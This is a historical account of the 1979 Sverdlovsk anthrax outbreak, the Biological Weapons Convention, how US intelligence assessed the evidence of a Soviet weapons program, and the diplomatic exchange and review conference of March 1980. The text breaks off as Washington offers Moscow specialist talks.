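# Western responses to the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and Soviet biological weapons evidence

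## The treaty, the laboratory and the outbreak of April 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city of 1.2 million in the Ural Mountains, now called Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States and its allies suspected that the bacteria had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, and that the laboratory was making weapons the Soviet Union had agreed by treaty to give up. They protested but imposed no penalty, and the Soviet program was still running when Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted to it in 1992. For more than a decade, Western governments had evidence that suggested a breach but did not prove it, and none of their experts could enter the site.

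### What the treaty bans

The treaty is usually called the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but its formal title, as reprinted by the National Academies Press, also mentions toxin weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, with the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain as its depositary governments.

The Biological Weapons Convention grew out of a British draft of 1969. Jenni Rissanen, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, recounts that most delegations received the draft coldly at first. Britain wanted to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the Soviet Union was among the states that objected. President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up American biological weapons helped the proposal, and in March 1971 Moscow suddenly dropped its objection and introduced a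 draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. That same year, according to Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the Soviet leadership issued the secret decree that launched its modern biological weapons program, much of which it later hid inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization.

Article I bans all weapons and delivery equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes. Because doctors and vaccine makers need the germs and toxins themselves, it bans those only when their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty uses this purpose test instead of a list of forbidden organisms. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but keeping them is illegal if the amount or kind makes sense only for a weapon.

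Under this test, even conclusive proof that anthrax had leaked from a Soviet army laboratory would not by itself establish a breach. An investigator would also need to know how much anthrax the laboratory held and for what purpose. The treaty allows governments a wide range of protective work. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law, lists vaccines, antidotes, protective gear and filtration systems as examples in his introductory note to the convention for the United Nations (2021), and adds that the treaty does not ban research on defenses against the prohibited weapons. Officials at the Sverdlovsk laboratory eventually said that in 1979 they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine.

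Two articles deal with suspected violations. Under Article V the parties promise to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problem that arises about the treaty. The article does not specify who calls a meeting, who chairs it or what happens if the accused state refuses to cooperate. An Article V consultation can serve as a kind of hearing. Rissanen describes a 1997 case in which Cuba alleged that an American crop-spraying plane had spread an insect pest over the island. Both governments presented evidence at a formal meeting, and nine of the twelve states that submitted opinions thought the evidence did not support Cuba. But the parties did not agree on that procedure until 1986, so in 1979 they had only the promise to consult.

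Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council, including all possible evidence, and every party promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Council and so held a veto. By the end of 2002, three decades after the signing, no state had lodged an Article VI complaint.

The treaty gives no one the job of checking compliance. Non-aligned states pressed for strict verification during the negotiations, but according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), Cold War tension led the negotiators to put the demand off. Other treaties of those years had some means of verification. Tuzmukhamedov cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the strategic arms agreements between Washington and Moscow,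 which relied on satellites and radar that needed no access to the other side's territory.

Neither model suited biological weapons very well. Fermenters make medicines, dairy products and alcohol as well as weapons agents, Smithson notes, and very little of a weapons laboratory's work is visible from outside. Many governments concluded that monitoring a biological ban was impossible. The BWC did, however, provide for a conference to review its operation after five years, which took place in March 1980, just as the news from Sverdlovsk was breaking.

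### Three forms of one disease

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it, *Bacillus anthracis*, forms tough spores when exposed to air, and these can lie in soil for decades until another animal picks them up. People catch it in three ways, each of which produces a different form of the disease.

Skin anthrax enters through a cut, typically in someone who has handled an infected animal, and forms a sore that turns into a black-crusted ulcer. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* (Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues, 2023) puts its death rate at about 20% without antibiotics and under 1% with them. Intestinal anthrax comes from eating contaminated meat. Estimates of its death rate run from 4% to 75%, probably because doctors have been able to study so few cases. Inhalational anthrax comes from breathing in spores. Immune cells in the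 lung carry the spores to the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest instead of destroying them. There the spores can germinate, and the bacteria enter the blood and release toxins that kill within days.

The form of anthrax points to its source. Contaminated meat can explain skin anthrax in butchers and intestinal anthrax in their customers, but not dozens of inhalational cases. Natural inhalational cases have occurred mostly in tanneries and woolen mills. The best-known modern cluster, at a textile factory in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 1957, consisted of five people, four of whom died. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, therefore treat inhalational anthrax as grounds for suspicion in itself.

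A doctor usually cannot tell which form of anthrax a dying patient has, because once the bacteria reach the blood, the same toxin does the damage whatever route they took. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government on the outbreak, judged in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988) that airborne and food-borne cases were "difficult or impossible to distinguish" by symptoms alone. He was then inclined to believe the Soviet account. Even an autopsy may not immediately show how the bacteria got in. To settle the question, an investigator needs well-preserved tissue or good information about where the victims had been and what they had eaten. Anthrax also occurred naturally in the region, where a Soviet publication had recorded 35 outbreaks between 1956 and 1968.

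### From the release to the last cases

Compound 19, the military microbiology facility, stood in the south of Sverdlovsk and included apartment houses for about 5,000 people. An army base, Compound 32, adjoined it to the south. Farther south were a neighborhood of small private houses and then a ceramics factory with some 1,500 daytime workers.

The spores most probably escaped on Monday 2 April 1979, while a steady wind was blowing from the north. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues inferred this date from weather records and the victims' whereabouts. The first illness they could date began on 4 April.

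On that day, in the telling of David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the chief doctor of one city hospital telephoned the chief physician of another to ask whether any of her patients were dying. He had seen two odd deaths that looked like severe pneumonia. He rang again the next day, with more. (These calls are hard to square with the case list that Meselson and colleagues later compiled, in which the earliest dated death falls on 8 April. Either the calls came a few days later than the doctors remembered, or the dead were among the four people for whom the list gives no date.)

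By 7 and 8 April hospital doctors were alarmed because apparently healthy workers from the southern district were dying suddenly, and everyone at first feared the disease was contagious. Jeanne Guillemin, the sociologist who ran the interviews with victims' families for the 1990s investigation, describes in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (2002) doctors and nurses who refused to come to work, and a few who stayed at their hospitals so as not to infect their families. On 10 April the pathologist Faina Abramova autopsied a body and recognized a pattern of bleeding over the brain typical of anthrax. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax the next day.

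That was nine days after the release. The Soviet military had told nobody what the disease was, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives had they known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Figures that Soviet doctors gave out in 1988 support this. Of the 96 patients they listed, 54 had been admitted by the end of 11 April, the day the laboratory had an answer. A warning on 3 April would have come before anyone on record had fallen ill, and the most common interval between exposure and symptoms was nine or ten days, long enough to hand out antibiotics.

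Once doctors had identified the disease, the response was large and quick. By about 10 April, a regional commission that included the Soviet deputy minister of health, Pyotr Burgasov, had taken charge. From 12 April, ambulances took most suspected cases to city hospital No. 40, which set aside areas for screening, mild skin cases, intensive care and autopsies. Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist who came from Moscow with a team, assured the staff that anthrax does not pass from person to person.

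Teams of hospital and factory workers went from house to house, disinfecting kitchens and sickrooms and giving the antibiotic tetracycline to patients' families. In mid-April, clinics in the affected district began vaccinating healthy adults aged 18 to 55. Meselson and colleagues reported that about 80% of the 59,000 eligible people had at least one injection. Guillemin, one of those colleagues, later gave lower numbers, about 30,000 out of 50,000, and found in interviews that harsh side effects had put people off. It is not clear which count is better, or how much the vaccine helped people who had already breathed in spores.

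The authorities told the public that infected meat had caused the outbreak. Newspapers and posters warned against uninspected meat and sick animals, and guards at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned meat arriving from the south. Livestock were in fact dying of anthrax in villages outside the city. But other measures were harder to reconcile with this explanation, since infected meat would not put spores on walls and treetops. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, police shot stray dogs, and work crews paved several dirt streets with asphalt.

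Under special burial rules, workers placed the bodies in coffins with chlorinated lime and buried them in one sector of a city cemetery. Police supervised the burials, and families were absent or at a distance. Guillemin met relatives who had feared that the police had taken the dead away for political crimes.

New cases declined through late April, and the last recorded illness began on 15 May. The typical victim was a middle-aged man. Of the 77 patients whom the 1990s investigators could document, 55 were male, none was younger than 24, and 18 worked at the ceramics factory. Patients who died did so an average of three days after their first symptoms.

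The KGB, the Soviet security police, then confiscated the hospital and public health records, but Abramova hid her notes and tissue samples. Without them, nobody could later have checked the official diagnosis of intestinal anthrax against the autopsy evidence.

A missing exhaust filter reportedly caused the leak, an explanation that is plausible but second-hand. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents by Wampler and Blanton (2001), relays an account from people who had worked in the Soviet program that maintenance staff failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent. Dhawan and colleagues add that the machinery ran for several hours without it. Smithson gives the same explanation and draws on *Biohazard* (1999), the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States. These accounts may rest on fewer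 independent sources than they seem to, and none quotes anyone who was on shift that day. In 1994, Meselson and colleagues said only that the cause remained to be learned.

### How many people died

The Soviet figure is 64. The doctors who presented the official account in 1988 attributed all 64 deaths to intestinal anthrax, and the KGB had a list of 64 names. In April 1992 a Russian law promised better pensions to the families of the dead, and four more families came forward, which brought the list to 68. Meselson and colleagues then removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man whose autopsy did, which makes 66. These three figures are really one count at different stages of checking. (Some later reviews, including that of Dhawan and colleagues, wrongly give 66 as the Soviet number.)

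There is much weaker evidence for the higher figures. A toll of about 105 comes from Alibek, though Dhawan and colleagues, who repeat it, credit it to witnesses. The figure of a thousand comes from *Possev*, a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt, which printed an anonymous report in January 1980 of 30 to 40 new cases a day for a month. Rumors that US agencies collected that year ran as high as 2,000. A CIA report of October 1979 had passed on a rumor of 40 to 60 deaths, which was much more accurate.

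Guillemin gives several reasons for doubting that hundreds died. If they had, Abramova's hidden records would show more cases than they do. The cemetery sector holds only sixty-odd graves. The pensions gave families a reason to come forward, but only four new families did. Her team also canvassed the southern district repeatedly for missing victims. The evidence is weakest for Compound 19, where the team held no household interviews and relied on what military officials said about deaths among the residents. A few unlisted deaths there are possible, but a thousand is not credible.

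### Dates from 1972 to 1994

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 April 1972 | The BWC opens for signature |
| 26 March 1975 | The BWC enters into force |
| 2 April 1979 | Anthrax spores escape from Compound 19 |
| 4 April to 15 May 1979 | Recorded victims fall ill |
| October 1979 | A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt prints the first brief report of a germ accident |
| March 1980 | Washington asks Moscow for an explanation and Moscow blames meat; the first BWC review conference meets |
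| September 1986 | The second review conference agrees on yearly exchanges of information, known as confidence-building measures |
| April 1988 | Soviet doctors present the tainted-meat explanation in the United States |
| 1989 | A senior scientist from the Soviet program defects |
| September 1991 | The third review conference sets up an expert group on verification |
| February to May 1992 | Yeltsin admits the program, first to President Bush and then in public |
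| June 1992 | Meselson's team begins work in Sverdlovsk |
| September 1992 | Russia, the United States and Britain agree on the Trilateral Statement, which provides for visits to biological sites |
| September 1994 | A special conference of BWC parties opens the way to talks on a verification protocol |
| November 1994 | *Science* publishes the study that traces the outbreak to Compound 19 |

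## How American intelligence built its case

The American case began with hearsay from a Soviet emigrant, who by mid-October 1979 had told American intelligence that an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk had killed 40 to 60 people that May. The CIA's report of 15 October, which Wampler and Blanton summarize, listed such an accident as one possible explanation among several. CIA analysts already suspected an installation in the city, and they thought the disease might be anthrax. But the deaths puzzled them, because they expected Soviet scientists to have an effective vaccine or antidote for any germ they worked with. They concluded that they had insufficient evidence to blame the "unlawful storage of a BW [biological warfare] agent".

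The explanation, which nobody in Washington could have known, was that Soviet doctors had both a vaccine and antibiotics, but the military had withheld information from them.

Two weeks later the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, circulated what looks like the same emigrant's account, along with reports that the military had quarantined the city in mid-May. The DIA also found nothing conclusive, and in November it still stressed in its weekly summary that little hard information supported the rumors.

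### One story, printed many times

The press told a more dramatic story. In *Russian germ war fiasco* (1980), Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet-born biochemist working in London, traced nearly every version back to *Possev*, an émigré magazine in Frankfurt. In early October 1979, *Possev* had printed a short unsigned item about a germ accident with several thousand deaths, which it wrongly placed in Novosibirsk, Siberia.

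The British magazine *Now!* put this story on its cover on 26 October and named two scientists as the heads of a secret bacteriological institute there. Medvedev knew of both men. One ran a nucleic acid laboratory and the other was deputy director of a genetics institute. Both often traveled abroad.

The January 1980 issue of *Possev* published the version of the story that lasted, in which an explosion at a military settlement in Sverdlovsk released a cloud of anthrax that the north wind carried, killing about a thousand people. Its anonymous author explained that rumors had gradually become detailed enough to form a picture of the event. In February the West German tabloid *Bild Zeitung* ran much the same account, and added that "a Western intelligence agency" had traced the explosion to a factory for germ bombs. The scientific journal *Nature* followed in late March with a report that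 also drew on the *Possev* article but did not name it.

Much of *Possev*'s report was true, including the disease, the compound, the week and the wind, so it is hard to judge how far the magazine influenced the intelligence agencies. Medvedev believed that the "new intelligence" Washington cited in March consisted of details from *Possev* that *Bild* had left out. He went too far, because the agencies also had satellite images, and the CIA's emigrant was probably not repeating the magazine. He had spoken of 40 to 60 deaths when *Possev* was printing several thousand.

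Still, there are signs that *Possev* influenced the CIA's reporting. On 16 January 1980 the CIA reported that the cause and scale of the accident were still matters of conjecture. An updated version on 28 January added claims that there had been an explosion at the laboratory and that the authorities had barred civilian doctors from treating the victims. *Possev* had just published similar claims. The CIA may have heard them from its own informants, but any informant who had read the magazine or heard the same rumors as the article's author was not an independent source.

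### A second look at the spring of 1979

As the stories spread, analysts went back to the satellite images and intercepted communications of the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had visited the city. The CIA reported on 16 January that the health minister had come too, probably to oversee the cleanup. It also judged that the Soviet authorities had not brought the situation under control until late May or early June.

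This was the first evidence that did not depend on hearsay, but it varied in value. Roadblocks and a visit from the health minister would fit an outbreak caused by bad meat equally well, and guards at the city's checkpoints were confiscating meat. Decontamination trucks around a military laboratory fit that explanation poorly, and a defense minister would have had little reason to get involved in a case of illegal butchering.

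The method was also a problem, because analysts were now searching for signs of a particular accident in images that had existed since the spring and had apparently alarmed no one. Wampler and Blanton call the signs "possibly corroborative", which seems fair.

The agencies soon used stronger language in their reports. In an undated memorandum from early 1980, the CIA called the evidence that the accident involved a biological warfare agent circumstantial but "compelling". It gave weight to the Soviets' almost exclusive use of military forces in the response and to their concealment of the disease. On 3 March the DIA added, correctly, that many of the victims had worked at a ceramics factory close to the military site. A drifting cloud would produce a cluster of cases at a workplace downwind, but so could a canteen selling infected meat.

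The DIA could not confirm that the Soviets were producing weapons, but it thought the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store of agents, and probably to weapons development or production.

### The assessment of March 1980

By mid-March, as Washington prepared to ask Moscow for an explanation, the intelligence agencies had agreed on a joint judgment. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, which brought the agencies together, set it out in little more than a page of its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980). The State Department sent the text of the assessment to the embassy in Moscow and the mission in Geneva on 15 March.

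The committee first identified the disease as "probably pulmonary anthrax", meaning the inhalational form. This was correct, but the committee had no tissue samples and could not have confirmed the diagnosis from second-hand reports of symptoms.

The committee then argued that there had been enough deaths to force a quarantine and that the outbreak had lasted until late May. These claims bear on how serious the outbreak was but are weak evidence of its cause. The quarantine is also doubtful. In a DIA cable of February 1982, an informant described no widespread limits on movement within the city, only certain closed areas.

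The case also relied on location. The committee attributed the outbreak to an accident at a military facility in the southwest of the city. American intelligence had long suspected the facility of biological warfare research. That was a legitimate reason to take the possibility of an accident there more seriously, since a rare disease near a suspect laboratory is stronger evidence of an accident than the same disease elsewhere.

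The committee's weakest argument was that the "official silence" on Sverdlovsk departed from the usual Soviet practice of announcing natural epidemics. Local authorities had not been silent. Medvedev pointed out that a city newspaper had carried three articles on anthrax in April 1979, and Meselson later reprinted a leaflet of 18 April, with a print run of 20,000, that warned one district about the disease and even listed its pulmonary form. Medvedev also described secrecy about epidemics as normal in the Soviet Union, and Meselson recalled that for years the state had withheld even ordinary health statistics. Moscow would probably have told foreigners nothing about a natural outbreak either, so its silence was poor evidence of a weapons accident.

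The committee also relied on informants, whose identities censors have blacked out of the published text. It reported that their accounts were technically accurate and agreed on the time, the place and the link to the military facility. The technical accuracy is some evidence that the accounts were true, because a person inventing a story would probably make medical mistakes. The agreement is weaker evidence, since the informants may all have heard the same rumors. According to Wampler and Blanton, most of them were passing on what Soviet doctors had told others.

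Defense Secretary Harold Brown told senators at a closed hearing in September 1980 that much of the evidence came from human sources and that "people can argue about their reliability". He himself thought the evidence rather reliable. His testimony appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Chemical Warfare* (1981).

Finally, the committee stated that it had considered explanations other than a large release from a biological warfare facility and found none adequate. It named only one, a badly run program for testing or producing vaccine, and gave no reasons for rejecting it. The laboratory's officials eventually claimed they had been doing vaccine work. The committee did not mention infected meat, which the Soviet government had not yet offered Washington as an explanation.

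The committee concluded from this evidence that there was a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare agent program at the Sverdlovsk facility. The State Department refused to join this conclusion. It agreed there was evidence that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but did not think there was enough to show that the facility was then producing biological weapons.

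### Where the spores came from and what they were for

The State Department's dissent usefully separates two questions that the other agencies had answered together: whether the spores came from the facility, and whether the treaty banned the work inside. Nobody on the committee disputed that the spores came from the facility. Satellite images, the wind and the victims' workplaces can help locate the source of an outbreak, but they cannot show why a laboratory was keeping the germ.

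The disagreement was over whether the accident had exposed an old store of anthrax kept for war or a program that was still running. Either would have breached the BWC, which bans stockpiling, so the State Department was not suggesting that the laboratory was innocent. The difference would have mattered to anyone planning a protest. A government might quietly destroy a leftover store once a rival complained, whereas a running program meant that the Soviet leadership had decided to cheat and was still doing so.

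The other agencies inferred the purpose from the quantity of agent at the source, which counts under the treaty's purpose test and was one of the few things an outsider could hope to estimate. The committee therefore used the treaty's own language, writing that the nature of the accident and the number of victims strongly indicated more of the agent than anyone would reasonably need for "prophylactic, protection, or other peaceful purposes".

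Analysts started with the number of people who had died and the dose each would have had to inhale, worked out how much anthrax must have been in the air, and compared the result with what a laboratory would need for peaceful work. The CIA reasoned this way in a classified report of 4 April 1980, quoted that November in The Washington Post's *Soviet Breaches of Treaty Promises* (1980). It put the toll at between 200 and 1,000, inferred that an extremely large number of spores had escaped, and took this to rule out peaceful or defensive research.

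The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a public booklet, explained the last step of the argument more fully. DIA analysts estimated that an accident in ordinary laboratory work might release a few grams of anthrax at most, while one in production or storage could release many kilograms. They put the Sverdlovsk release at up to 10 kilograms, far too much for laboratory work. A release of only a gram could have come from a lawful laboratory and would have revealed very little about the purpose of the work.

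The inference therefore depended on uncertain numbers. The real toll was under 70, so analysts who started from a thousand deaths would have overestimated the release roughly fifteenfold if their other assumptions were right. Those about doses and how spores spread were even less certain, and in the 1990s experts were arguing over whether milligrams or kilograms had escaped.

Nor is there a fixed amount that peaceful work requires. Medvedev argued in 1980 that making anthrax vaccine already meant growing the bacteria on a large scale. (This is weaker than it sounds. He believed that the vaccine contained fully virulent bacteria, but Soviet manufacturers used a weakened strain, and a leak of that would not have killed dozens of people.)

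Confirming the source of the outbreak did not settle the purpose of the work at the military facility. When a 1994 study by Meselson and colleagues traced the outbreak there, The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported only that the study "raises the possibility" of experiments that broke the treaty.

### What the analysts got right and wrong

The agencies were right on the main points. The victims had breathed in spores, the spores came from Compound 19, and the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program. Most of the agencies' errors were in the details and tended to make the event look larger and more military than it was.

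One example is the explosion, which Brown told the senators a number of sources had reported. The Washington Post column described a loud blast that jolted residents in late April, more than three weeks after the spores escaped. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still thought a pressurized system had probably exploded. People who had worked in the Soviet program later blamed a missing filter, a failure that nobody in the city would have heard. The rumor may have begun with a cover story that a gas explosion had killed 100. In October 1980 the DIA received a report from an observer in Sverdlovsk that people there were still repeating that story.

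The CIA's first estimate of the death toll, the emigrant's 40 to 60, was its most accurate, and the estimates became less accurate as more reports came in. By September 1980 Brown was telling the Senate that as many as 1,000 residents might have died, a figure *Possev* had printed in January. In 1986 the DIA's booklet still mentioned reports of 1,000 or more cases.

The military takeover of the hospital seems not to have happened. The claim that the authorities had shut out civilian doctors reappeared in the 1986 booklet as "total military control within two weeks". Visiting Soviet doctors denied it in 1988, but their denial is weak evidence because on the same visit they also denied that anyone had caught inhalational anthrax. However, Nikiforov, who set up the hospital's special wards, held a post at a civilian medical institute, and civilians did much of the disinfection. There probably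 were soldiers and decontamination trucks around the compound, and rumor may have placed them at the hospital instead.

The analysts wrongly believed that inhaled anthrax would cause symptoms within days, but people kept dying for nearly two months. So they proposed that the first victims had inhaled spores and later ones had eaten meat from cattle contaminated by the cloud. The American account therefore included infected meat, as the Soviet one did. Meselson doubted the CIA's sources partly because he saw no evidence of the intestinal cases that this theory required.

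Medvedev shared the agencies' belief that inhalational anthrax causes symptoms within days, but he used it against them. He argued that if the epidemic had really lasted a month, inhalation could explain only its first few days. Both sides were wrong about the timing. Studies from the 1950s, which investigators rediscovered in the 1990s, had indicated that symptoms can take weeks to appear, so a single release on one day was enough to explain the whole outbreak.

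### From "high probability" to "possible"

In public the administration was more cautious than the committee had been. According to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon*, a State Department spokesman spoke in March 1980 of "disturbing indications" of a breach, and of an epidemic that "may have resulted" from exposure to a biological warfare agent. In September Brown conceded in his written statement that the government did not have enough evidence for an unambiguous conclusion, but said the facts it had did not support the Soviet explanation. When Senator Gordon Humphrey asked him whether the Soviets were lying, Brown would not say so. He replied that without complete information one could only judge whether the explanation was consistent with what one knew, and that Moscow might still offer an account that would convince him.

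By the autumn of 1981 the secret judgment had also become more cautious. A memorandum of 23 October, apparently from the Army staff, recorded the view of a working group under the same interagency committee. The group now saw a "high probability" only that the Soviets retained some anthrax for biological warfare, and it called an active program at the Sverdlovsk facility "possible". This was close to what the State Department had argued in its dissent nineteen months earlier.

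The memorandum still put the release at tens of kilograms, so a smaller estimate of the accident does not explain the change. It also described "compelling circumstantial evidence" that the Soviets had maintained an active program at Sverdlovsk since at least 1972. The analysts may have become less sure that the work continued there after the accident. If so, their doubt was justified, since Wampler and Blanton relate that the Soviets had to stop producing anthrax at Sverdlovsk and set up a new facility at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to replace the lost production.

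Officials drafting policy that same month used firmer language. *CBW SIG Issues* (1981), an options paper sent to senior Reagan administration officials on 2 October, proposed a meeting of BWC parties "in light of Soviet non-compliance", without qualification. The paper also covered yellow rain, the new American allegation that Soviet allies were using toxin weapons in Southeast Asia, so officials were by then considering the two accusations together.

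## The challenge of March 1980 and the tainted-meat answer

The United States first raised its suspicions with the Soviet Union on Monday 17 March 1980. By then, American intelligence had been collecting reports of the outbreak for at least five months. The first conference to review the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had been meeting in Geneva for two weeks and was due to close that Friday.

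### Why Washington acted in March

American officials explained the timing partly by the state of their evidence. According to Beecher (1980), in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim*, a Boston Globe report of 29 March, they had learned of the incident soon after it happened but did not think the case for a violation was strong until émigrés reached the West with confirming details in the previous month or so. However, the CIA's first known report came six months after the incident. The rest of their account fits the timing of the diplomacy, since the American ambassador went to the Soviet Foreign Ministry two days after the State Department cabled him the joint intelligence assessment.

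An American diplomat told the Soviets that, with the evidence growing, his government had to raise the matter before the review conference ended. Washington could have asked for consultations under Article V of the treaty at any time, but most of the other parties were in Geneva that month and would not meet for another review until 1985 at the earliest.

Five years earlier the United States had let similar suspicions drop. In 1975, Beecher's sources told him, satellite photographs suggested that the Soviet Union was expanding its germ warfare plants at Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Omutninsk when it should have been dismantling them. The photographs were not conclusive, and the administration decided not to mention them to Moscow, partly to protect détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers. (By 1980 the agencies had cleared Omutninsk, wrongly. Biopreparat ran a plant there.)

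By March 1980 there was little détente left to protect. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December, and President Carter had asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. An accusation would therefore do less diplomatic damage than before. At about the same time, the evidence had become stronger than it was in 1975, because people had died. It is hard to say which change mattered more, but if relations had been warmer, Washington might well have asked the same question without telling reporters.

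### From 17 to 21 March

Ambassador Thomas Watson delivered the American démarche, a formal diplomatic representation, to First Deputy Foreign Minister Georgi Korniyenko on 17 March. On 18 March David Passage, a State Department spokesman, told a press conference that an "outbreak of disease" in Sverdlovsk had raised questions about Soviet compliance with the treaty. The next morning the story made headlines in much of the West.

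The Soviet answer came on 20 March. Viktor Komplektov, who ran the Foreign Ministry's USA department, insisted on seeing the embassy's acting second-in-command before noon, and the Americans guessed that the ministry was about to give the answer to the press. Komplektov delivered an oral statement and handed over a copy. The embassy's translation appears in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980).

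Washington's first reaction was confused. Time reported that a State Department spokesman called the Soviet explanation "plausible", and that senior department officials then let it be known that they were not satisfied. The magazine presented the episode as typical of an administration that overreacted to the Soviet Union and sent conflicting signals.

In Geneva the Soviet delegate dismissed the suspicions as a symptom of "anti-Soviet hysteria" over Afghanistan. At the conference's final plenary session, Viktor Issraelyan, the head of the Soviet delegation, told the other parties that infected meat had caused an outbreak of anthrax in the Sverdlovsk area in March and April 1979. The American representative, Charles Flowerree, neither accepted nor contradicted this. He took note of the information and reserved his government's right to examine the question further under the treaty, "in a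 constructive spirit".

### The Soviet reply, claim by claim

Komplektov began with an assurance that the Soviet Union strictly observed the BWC. He said that Soviet state institutions guaranteed this and that in June 1975 the Soviet representative had told the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that the country possessed none of the agents, toxins, weapons or delivery equipment "indicated in Article 1". Outsiders could not check any of this. Because the treaty bans agents according to their purpose, a government that kept anthrax to test vaccines could honestly have made the same statement.

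Komplektov did not mention Compound 19 or any other military site. He neither denied that the army kept anthrax in Sverdlovsk nor attributed it to vaccine research, as the laboratory's officials eventually did. An accident during vaccine work would have been harder for Washington to rebut than tainted meat. The State Department itself doubted that the evidence showed current weapons production. But the Soviet government would have had to admit the leak and face questions about how much anthrax the laboratory held.

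He said very little about the outbreak. He called it an "ordinary outbreak" that had begun among animals from natural causes, and said people had caught the intestinal form by eating meat from cattle that sellers had not put through the required veterinary checks. He gave no number of cases and mentioned no deaths. He named no farm, market or district, which left American specialists nothing to test.

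The Soviet account was partly true, since livestock had died of anthrax outside the city. But the human victims had inhaled spores, and the first recorded human case was in April. Dating the outbreak from March helped the Soviet account, because infected meat could explain the human cases only if livestock had fallen ill first.

Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, recalled decades later that the timing and pattern of the cases had pointed to a single airborne release, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. He and his colleagues nevertheless spent months seizing and testing meat. His recollection is good evidence that some local specialists knew at the time that the official cause was wrong, but it does not show what the diplomats knew. Komplektov may simply have repeated what the military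 and the health ministry had told his superiors.

The Soviet account was closer to the facts than the American one on two points. Komplektov said that there had been no quarantine of any kind, whereas the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee had told the embassy five days earlier that the deaths had forced the authorities to impose one. His denial was too broad, but the authorities do not seem to have sealed off the city. He also said, correctly, that the press had warned the public, while the committee had wrongly complained of "official silence". An American diplomat who trusted the secret assessment would have thought both statements were lies.

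Komplektov then argued that the United States had no basis for asking about the outbreak because it had nothing to do with the treaty. He was assuming that the victims had eaten infected meat, which would have made the treaty irrelevant, but Washington wanted to discuss whether they had. Even a mistaken suspicion is surely one of the problems that Article V obliges the parties to discuss. For years afterwards, Moscow maintained that the duty to consult did not apply because the outbreak was an internal public health matter. The United Nations Association of Germany (DGVN) disagreed in its account of the conference, *B-Waffen-Konvention* (1980), which held that Article V obliged the Soviet Union to clarify the matter.

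Komplektov ended the statement by attacking American motives. He said that someone wanted to use an invented pretext to cast a shadow on the treaty while the parties were reviewing it, and that this could only damage arms control. The American diplomat replied that he would pass the statement on but could not accept its allegations about his government's motives.

The Soviet press was much ruder. The news agency TASS called the American allegations "brazen anti-Soviet forgeries" and said Washington had spread them as an excuse to stockpile its own biological weapons. On 24 March it published an article, "A Germ of Lying", that accused the Americans of spurring on the arms race and waging psychological warfare. Wampler and Blanton describe the article as typical of the Soviet response.

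### What the conference decided

Of the 87 parties to the convention, 53 attended the conference, along with eight states that had signed but not ratified it. Most speakers praised the convention. Western and developing countries complained mainly that it lacked adequate means of verification and that two important states, France and China, had not joined.

Sweden, speaking for the neutral countries, asked for stricter controls, in particular on-site investigations when a party alleged a breach. The Security Council could already order such an investigation, but the Soviet Union could veto it. The rumors about Sverdlovsk gave fresh support to the demand for better controls, according to DGVN, but the Swedish proposal failed.

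The parties adopted their final declaration by consensus, so the Soviet Union had to agree to all of it. They declared that the ban in Article I had proved sufficient and would cover future scientific developments. They also recorded that no party had so far found it necessary to complain to the Security Council. The United States joined this consensus the same week it challenged Moscow.

The parties made one modest addition to the consultation procedure by agreeing that Article V gave any party the right to request a meeting of experts, open to all parties. They noted their disagreement over whether Article V was adequate and put that question off to "an appropriate time". They did not agree on a procedure for the meetings until 1986.

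Flowerree had told the conference that the United States was already in the opening stage of Article V consultations with the Soviet Union, and Washington still thought so when the conference closed. Moscow did not accept that the treaty applied at all and thought it had disposed of a slander.

### The offer of specialist talks

On 28 March the United States rejected the tainted-meat explanation and offered Moscow confidential talks among specialists. Beecher's report the next morning explained the reasons for both steps.

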